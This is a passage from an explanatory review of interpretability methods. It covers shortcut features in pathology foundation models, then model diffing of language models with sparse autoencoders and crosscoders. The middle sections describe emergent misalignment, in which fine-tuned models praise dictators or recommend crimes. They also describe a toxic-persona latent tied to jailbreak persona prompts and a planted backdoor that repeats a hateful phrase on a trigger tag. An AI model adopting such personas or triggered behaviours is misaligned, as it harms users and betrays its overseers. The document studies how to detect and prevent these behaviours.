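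The most systematic evidence for the link comes from a later study by Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. Like Carretero and colleagues, they made hospital and diagnosis increasingly correlated in the target training data and measured how much accuracy fell. They trained linear heads on 20 frozen backbones. When the test images came from hospitals represented in training, the rank correlation between a backbone's robustness index and its resistance to this loss of accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the dataset.

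This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that how strongly a feature is encoded doesn't determine how much a prediction depends on it. But they compared different patient characteristics within the same models, while Grisi and colleagues compared one characteristic across models, using target data designed so that it could serve as a shortcut. When a feature helps predict the labels in the target data, a head apparently relies on it more if the backbone encodes it more strongly.

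Models that encode an artifact more weakly do not always perform better on new data. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate tissue and measured how well each one's representation predicted which of nine slides a patch came from, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 90.3%, for HistoEncoder, a model trained specifically on prostate tissue. HistoEncoder was also the best at grading patches from slides it had not seen, at 59.7%. The corresponding figures for Virchow2 were 81.0% and 47.2%. With nine slides, these figures are uncertain, but they show that a model can encode both the slide artifact and the biology unusually well, in which case choosing the model with the weakest artifact would be a mistake.

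### A margin for every image

The robustness index has weaknesses that make models hard to compare. It counts neighbours but ignores how close they are. It also leaves out every patch with no informative neighbours, and Grisi and colleagues show that this excludes most of the data in one lymph-node tissue dataset. There the index uses 11 neighbours per patch, but the first informative neighbour typically appears at around rank 149. As a result, only 10% to 46% of the patches contribute, and the set differs between models.

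Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it finds the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. If d(SO) and d(OS) are the average distances to them, the margin of the patch is

margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

If a patch is at distance 0.2 from the nearest tissue of the same class in other hospitals, and at distance 0.3 from the nearest tissue of another class in its own hospital, its margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that the tissue of another class from the same hospital is closer.

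On the lymph-node dataset, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest, at 0.20, and Hibou-L had the lowest, at −0.44. The rankings agree closely with the old index, so the new measure adds little to deciding which model is best on average. It is more useful for finding the patches on which a model is vulnerable. Although Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, 13% of patches had a margin of zero or less with Virchow2, compared with 23% with CONCH. For every model, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin.

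A control in the same study shows that pretraining on tissue can make the problem worse. DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, had a median margin of 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models. It was also the worst at distinguishing tumours from normal tissue, which makes it a poor choice for diagnosis. But it could not have learned hospital signatures from its training photographs, which suggests that some pathology models learned to respond to them during pretraining. This fits the explanation Kauffmann and colleagues give for logos and people, since learning without labels rewards any recurring pattern that helps to tell images apart.

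### Repairing pathology models

The easiest repairs don't change the backbone. Engineers can standardise the images' colours or correct the representations afterwards. Kömen and colleagues found that such methods considerably reduced, but didn't eliminate, errors caused by differences between hospitals.

Carretero and colleagues got a less favourable result with ComBat, a widely used correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the numbers in the representation and then reverses this. They averaged each model's accuracy over the whole range of correlations between hospital and diagnosis. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and method of combining patches, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It often helped on one breast-cancer dataset and almost always hurt on another. ComBat may lower accuracy because, when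 most tumours in the training data come from one hospital, the difference between hospitals is partly a difference between tumour and healthy tissue, and the correction can remove both.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, instead changed the backbones, fine-tuning ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. All ten improved, and their average index on PathoROB rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 gained the most, rising from 0.47 to 0.81. Among the models that started low, the older Phikon gained the least, rising from 0.48 to 0.63.

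Before fine-tuning, clustering lymph-node patches by their Phikon-v2 features produced groups that partly matched the hospitals (agreement of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match) but not whether the tissue contained cancer (0.00). After fine-tuning, the agreement was 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer. None of these hospitals had contributed images to the fine-tuning. Other performance improved slightly. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on a set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9% to 56.6%.

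Filiot and colleagues didn't publish their training objective or data, as a second paper on fine-tuning points out. That paper, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), gives a full account of its own method, SPECTRA. The dataset shows 16,278 locations on a sample containing 46 kinds of tissue, each under every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. SPECTRA trains on only 50 of these 91 combinations, those of ten stains and five scanners. At each step, it takes 900 locations under two of the 50. For a patch from the first, the network has to pick out the same location among all 900 patches from the second. Apart from some extra weights, the loss is

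−log [ exp(s/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/0.07) ]

where s is the similarity to the correct patch and the sum runs over all 900 candidates. Since every candidate has the same stain and scanner, these can't help the network to find the match, and only the tissue can. The training changes less than 5% as many parameters as the backbone contains.

The two methods reach similar scores on the models they share:

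| Model | Original index | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The SPECTRA scores are slightly inflated because its developers used the same index to decide when to stop training. They also tested the models on the 41 combinations of stain and scanner left out of training. There, the models found the matching location among 256 candidates much more often than before fine-tuning, although the tissue itself had appeared in training. Several models' confidence matched their accuracy less well after fine-tuning.

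Both repairs work for the same reason that full fine-tuning on balanced data corrected the yellow square in Salman and colleagues' experiments: the training data contain the artifact and show that it is irrelevant. The repairs change which images lie close together, but some hospital information may remain in the representation. Filiot and colleagues measured downstream performance with benchmarks of accuracy on ordinary tasks. A more direct test would train heads on the repaired backbones using data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated, as Carretero and colleagues did with the original backbones.

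### What each approach needs to know

Calculating the robustness index and the margin requires knowing the class and hospital of every image. It also requires data in which each class comes from several hospitals and each hospital has several classes. This takes extra work with The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections, because each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. Patches with the same code therefore always have the same cancer type, so researchers have to group the codes by institution before they can calculate either measure.

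BiLRP needs none of these labels. It could reveal the text on the X-rays to someone who didn't know that there were two collections, whereas comparing accuracy for GitHub and the NIH required knowing that. It does need access to the network's weights and a person who can recognise that the highlighted parts don't belong. What it reveals also depends on which pairs of images that person examines, and a few striking pairs don't show how common an artifact is.

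The approaches are also likely to miss different things. A map can highlight a logo in the corner of an image, but a stain colours the whole tissue. If two tumour patches have similar representations because both are slightly too pink, BiLRP may well connect tumour cells in one with tumour cells in the other, and a pathologist would find nothing wrong. Counting neighbours would detect the stain if it varies between hospitals, but not an artifact that nobody has labelled, such as pen marks that occur equally often everywhere. It also cannot identify what in the images is responsible, because a hospital label covers stains, scanners and storage, as well as real differences between patients that may be medically relevant.

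An engineer could use the margins to choose which similarities to explain with BiLRP. Patches with strongly negative margins are close to tissue of another class from the same hospital, and explaining those similarities might show whether a visible mark is responsible. If the map highlights only ordinary tissue, the cause is more likely something diffuse like colour or sharpness, and the engineer would have to alter these in the images to test that.

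## Comparing internal features before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of text can change its answers to every kind of question. An attribution map can highlight the words of a question that led to a bad answer, but the model handled the same words well before fine-tuning, so the map doesn't show what changed inside the model. To find that change, researchers compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. The comparison can identify and name a feature that fine-tuning has brought into use, and researchers can then alter that feature to test whether it affects the answers.

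The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data in one narrow area misbehaves in many others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and what the examples imply about the character or intentions of whoever is answering also seems to matter.

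### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every word or piece of a word as a vector of several thousand numbers. As in image backbones, a single number rarely has a clear meaning, and the model probably stores more features than the vector has numbers by representing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to recover these directions from the vectors at one layer.

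Its encoder turns a vector x into a long list of activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, none of them negative. Its decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction dᵢ for each activation:

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

An activation and its direction together form a latent. There are many more latents than numbers in x, but training keeps most activations at zero. The standard loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give it, is the average of

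‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous activations.

Suppose the model produces the vector (3, 4) whenever a text is sarcastic. The autoencoder could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs an activation of only 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training will tend to produce a latent for sarcasm if sarcasm is common enough. Researchers name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation that needs testing.

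### A toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers. Versions without safety training also became misaligned, so losing safety training can't be the whole explanation.

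They searched for the responsible features in four steps:

1. Record the average activation of every latent on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activation increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the model with each of these latents and keep the ones that most affect misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining latents most.

Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's own vector h while it is answering:

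h → h + αdᵢ

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Because steering changes the feature without changing the prompt, it tests whether the model uses the feature, which a probe cannot do. If α is too large, the model produces nonsense, so the researchers used only values of α for which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

Of the ten remaining latents, the most effective one responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues call this latent the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

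One proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features that represent such characters. These features also affect the model's answers on other subjects.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel out. Of the 126 latents they selected by description, 25 caused misalignment when added. Adding the strongest made 62% of a Gemma model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

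Strong steering in any direction might disturb a model, so the researchers also steered three of the models with latents drawn at random from the same pool of most-changed latents. At the best usable strength, the random latents produced average misalignment of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected latents. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the feature represents.

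But how much a latent's activation changed did not predict how much misalignment it caused. Some latents that caused a lot of misalignment when added did not consistently reduce it when subtracted from a misaligned model. The features that changed most are therefore only candidate causes, and a feature that causes misalignment when added to a healthy model may not be one that the misaligned model depends on.

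Comparing features may also give earlier warning than testing the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona latent became more active at 5% bad data, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. They acknowledge this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and a grader could easily recognise it. When they ranked latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But choosing among those 100 by steering would have required some idea of the behaviour to measure.

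### How easily good behaviour returns

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it further on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. When they used correct health advice instead, the score was 0.5%.

However, after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. The health advice had reduced the broad misbehaviour more than the narrow habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level after 180 steps.

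Training a model to behave well doesn't always generalize this easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases similar to a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to almost nothing, even though the training material was less like the test.

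The two findings are compatible. GPT-4o had behaved well until recently, so a few good examples may have been enough to restore a disposition it still had. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to improve behaviour that was already faulty. Their audits also show why a low score after retraining is weak evidence if the test resembles the retraining data.

### Crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can show that an existing feature has become more active, but it has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) proposes fine-tuning the autoencoder as well and seeing how its latents change. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduces another solution, the crosscoder, which learns a single set of latents for both the original and fine-tuned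 models.

The same text passes through both models, which gives a vector a from the base model and a vector b from the fine-tuned one. The encoder combines them into one list of activations:

f = max(0, E₁a + E₂b + c)

where E₁, E₂ and c are trained parameters. Each latent has one activation but two directions, dᵢ for the base model and eᵢ for the fine-tuned one. The decoder uses the first set to rebuild a and the second to rebuild b. The loss is

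‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's vectors, its direction for the base model has no use and the penalty shrinks it. The relative decoder size measures this:

r = ‖eᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

A latent counts as shared if r is near 0.5, specific to the fine-tuned model if r is near 1, and specific to the base model if r is near 0. For lengths of 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, r is 0.75, which suggests a feature that exists in both models but is stronger after fine-tuning.

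The penalty adds the two lengths separately to encourage the removal of a direction that is much smaller than the other. Suppose eᵢ has length 1 and dᵢ has length 0.1. Dropping dᵢ reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty treated the two as one long vector, dropping dᵢ would only reduce its length from 1.005 to 1, so there would be almost no pressure to remove the smaller direction. Adding the lengths makes it easier to see which latents belong to only one model, but it can also remove a direction that the base model uses.

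### Why a feature can falsely appear new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which the standard crosscoder can make an old feature look new. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one, and λ is 1. For an activation of 1, the crosscoder chooses the length s of each direction to minimise

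(0.4 − s)² + s for the base model and (1 − s)² + s for the fine-tuned model.

The best lengths are 0 and 0.5, so r equals 1. The latent appears specific to the fine-tuned model, although the concept is 40% as strong in the base model.

The second fault is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept present in both models with one latent that has a direction for each model, or with two separate latents, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, so nothing in the loss prevents the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept, which can make the fine-tuned model's latent look like a new concept.

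To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of an apparently new latent that best fits the base model's vectors, do the same for the fine-tuned model, and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example above, the ratio is 0.4. They detect shrinkage by applying the same test to what the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by applying it to what other latents rebuilt.

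Minder and colleagues tested a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, comparing the pretrained model with its chat version. It marked 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them had at least one of the two faults. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, so splitting a concept uses up two of the limited places instead of one. This crosscoder marked fewer latents as specific to the chat model, but more of them really were. These included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

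Crosscoders are also biased in the opposite direction, towards shared features. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model that uses it and adds 1 to the penalty for each. A latent shared by two models then has a net benefit of 4, compared with 2 for a latent used by only one. Because the number of latents is limited, training favours the shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the remaining model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things, probably because a latent used by only one model has to represent more to provide as much benefit as a shared one.

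To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on them, so that they would capture most of what the two models have in common. They tested this on a model with a planted backdoor that made it repeat a hateful phrase when a certain tag appeared. Most of the model-specific latents now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

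### The 2026 variants

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further by dividing all the latents in advance into shared ones and ones reserved for each model. A latent reserved for one model cannot help reconstruct the other model's vectors. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, this design found more of the specific concepts than earlier crosscoders did, especially when there were few latents. It also generally produced more false positives. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

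With this design, however, r is 1 for every latent reserved for the fine-tuned model, whatever the latent has learned, so relative size is no longer evidence that a latent is specific to that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken so used a different test. They translated each latent into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steered both models and compared the effects. They counted a latent as specific to one model if it had no similar effect in the other. By this measure, their design also did better than a standard crosscoder on two real models, Llama and Qwen.

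Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, deal with narrow fine-tuning, where the changes may be too small for an ordinary crosscoder to find worth representing. They add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

‖(b − a) − Σᵢ fᵢ(eᵢ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum leaves out the latents reserved for shared features, so only the remaining latents can account for what changed. Some of the training text is answers written by the two models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

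In tests on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs, a secret word and emergent misalignment, the method found a latent that explained the change in all ten. The version with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When a model was compared with an identical copy of itself, every r lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

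Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they use the term for the rate at which the method failed to find a working latent, which is a miss rate. They tested the three highest-ranked latents for each model, and in most cases only the first had an effect, so an auditor would still need steering to find the right one.

In the models with emergent misalignment, one latent controlled misaligned answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the misalignment latent to the base model also made that model misaligned. So a latent that stands out in the comparison isn't necessarily a new feature, since fine-tuning may only have made an existing one more active.

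### Removing or adding a persona subspace

If emergent misalignment depends on a pre-existing structure, removing that structure during fine-tuning should prevent it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model.

Nadaf first identified the structure without using any misaligned model. He ran the same response through the model twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the prompt changed, so the difference between the two sets of vectors reflected the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference formed a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional vector space. The subspaces for four unrelated domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones.

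Nadaf removed the subspace during fine-tuning by subtracting from each vector its component in that subspace, at three layers and on every pass through the model. If the subspace were the first coordinate, this would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model while it generated answers. The table gives the results.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
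| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| Original model | 0.0% |
| Original model with the persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |
| Original model with a random vector added | 0.0% |

These results are stronger causal evidence than steering with latents found in a misaligned model, because Nadaf chose the subspace before looking at any misaligned model. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so it seems to matter more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards, although the later intervention may have been too weak.

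How the subspace is removed also matters. Preventing weight updates along it had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The model can evidently learn to produce activity in the subspace through other weight changes. Nadaf also cites an experiment on another model in which steering away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning increased misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the steering.

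The main weakness is that the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The model's adherence to the bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000, where 1 is complete adherence. The model may have lost a structure for misalignment, or the ability to represent any bad character. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace but probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it may have disrupted the model less.

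Nadaf ran all the experiments on one model, and the control that Betley and colleagues used to define the effect failed on it. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was presented as teaching material. The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but it could have come from either pretraining or instruction tuning, because Nadaf didn't examine the pretrained model.

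### Tracing persona features to documents

Vetter and colleagues looked for the kinds of pretraining text that activate such features. The developers of the four models they studied have not published the pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents from an open collection instead. For each of 23 latents that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the latent's average activation.

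The highest-ranked documents often described villains, domination or manipulation. Many were blog posts on political or moral subjects, or fan pages about fictional characters. Latents for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone across many subjects, so filtering pretraining data by topic would miss much of this material. The link between documents and features is only a correlation. A document that activates a feature may not have helped create it, and may not even have been in the model's training data.

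They then fine-tuned models on the documents to see whether this would cause misalignment. A language model wrote a matching question for each document and cleaned up its formatting, but kept its content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When a language model instead used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate rose to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% incoherent. New questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0% under the same conditions, so both content and form contributed.

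However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning models on human-written chemistry questions and answers from an online forum did produce broad misalignment. The two results may differ because the forum answers were written as replies to questions, whereas the web documents were paired with questions afterwards. If so, the misalignment depends on whether the text was written as an answer, not on whether a machine wrote it.

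The forum data are harder to reconcile with the persona account. Zhang and colleagues made one dataset from the most upvoted answers and another from the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, even though good chemistry answers do little to suggest a villainous persona.

### Misalignment as a by-product of optimisation

Fine-tuning may also spread bad behaviour just by changing features that many tasks share. In the linear classifier discussed earlier, a training step on one input x changes the score of another input z in proportion to x·z. Training a language model on financial questions will therefore also change its answers to other questions, to the extent that their representations overlap with those of the financial questions.

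Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed a model's vectors for the training prompts. From the directions of these changes, they could largely reconstruct the changes for unrelated test prompts (cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9). At a middle layer, test prompts whose representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed more like them. This overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

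Misalignment also tended to be greater when training loss was lower. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, and the runs that fitted the advice better generally gave worse answers elsewhere. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84. No schedule produced much better alignment than the others at a similar training loss.

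Nadaf's measurements suggest that both explanations are partly right. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to aligned ones, but so did a step on the same code presented as teaching material. The difference between the two was only about 7% of the effect they shared, and a step on ordinary chat had a slightly stronger effect than insecure code. Most of the initial change was therefore unrelated to bad intent. But general overlap doesn't explain why removing the persona subspace prevented misalignment when removing a random subspace did not.

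### Persona-model collapse

The persona account assumes that the model can still represent a full range of characters and has only shifted towards a bad one. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

In one experiment, models played 100 different people and answered 30 moral questions ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, the consistency of a character's repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning itself, whatever the data. The models showed no detectable decline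 on a standard test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play a toxic character, the models gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without playing a character, gave high ratings to nearly every question. This is evidence against the idea that the training simply switched the models to a toxic persona, at least for the characters tested.

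To look for the damage inside a model, they recorded Qwen3-235B's vectors for 1,000 personas and calculated the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and variances of 3 and 1 give 1.6, so the ratio measures how many directions the differences between characters effectively use. At the last layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than before, and secure code accounted for only about a third of that drop. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two kinds of code differed by only half a percentage point. With one training run for each, the evidence for internal damage is weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

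Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and a shift towards toxic characters can occur together. To separate the two effects, they suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the model still became misaligned, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

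## Why an attribution map can miss an inherited feature

An attribution map that highlights the animal in a photograph seems to show that the model doesn't rely on the background. This is hard to check in an ordinary network, because nobody knows for certain which features it uses. Researchers have therefore trained networks to rely on a shortcut they chose, then tested whether the maps reveal it and whether people reading the maps notice it.

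### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they tested it on the backgrounds alone, it gave 97% of them the label of the animal they had been paired with in training, so it had clearly learned to classify by background.

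The maps reflected this. The researchers measured each map's structural similarity to an ideal map that gives all the attribution to the background. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, and identical images score 1. Of the 15 attribution methods, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while a random map scored almost zero.

People who read the maps were less decisive. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median was 2 with the first two methods and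 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants said that the maps highlighted something they didn't expect, but some recommended the model anyway.

They rejected other faulty models much more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted labels were wrong. That clue may be missing with a transferred model, which can inherit a shortcut and still label ordinary target images correctly.

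### When nobody has named the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees, and recognise dog breeds. In each case they planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of the training images. They counted a network as relying on this signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

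They then computed three scores, all of them structural similarities between maps:

- **Known signal** compares the shortcut network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the shortcut network's map with a normal network's map for an image without the signal. A high score means that someone who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
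- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps for an image containing the signal. A high score means that the normal network appears to rely on the signal too.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
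|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods mark the tag reasonably well when it is in the image, but none reveals the blur, even to a reader who knows to look for it. This matters for medical foundation models because the staining or sharpness characteristic of a hospital's images is more like the blur than the tag.

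The researchers conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps would not alert an engineer to an unknown signal. The scores alone don't quite establish this, because values of 0.35 to 0.39 are low, which means the two networks' maps of ordinary hands differ. But two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and an engineer usually has only one network to examine. Even an engineer who noticed that a map of a hand was slightly unusual could not tell from it that a tag was the cause.

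The false alarms are clearest in the photographs of dogs, where the tag stood out about equally whether or not the network used it. Integrated gradients matched the ideal map of the tag at 0.79 for the network that relied on the tag and at 0.77 for the normal network. With plain gradients, the normal network scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model, and the table gives the medians.

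| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to clearly reject the shortcut model. SmoothGrad maps made them somewhat less confident in it, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. With a warning, only the concept scores led them to reject it. These scores come from TCAV, in which the user collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and measures how strongly a class score responds to it. TCAV can therefore test only concepts that someone has already thought of. The medians are rough, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model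 higher than the normal one.

### Watermarks that the network doesn't use

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms in more detail. They made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first dataset, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first dataset used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same correlation, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

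The researchers then gave all the networks the same test images with and without a watermark, and measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Across five attribution methods, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure. Whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as a clue explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

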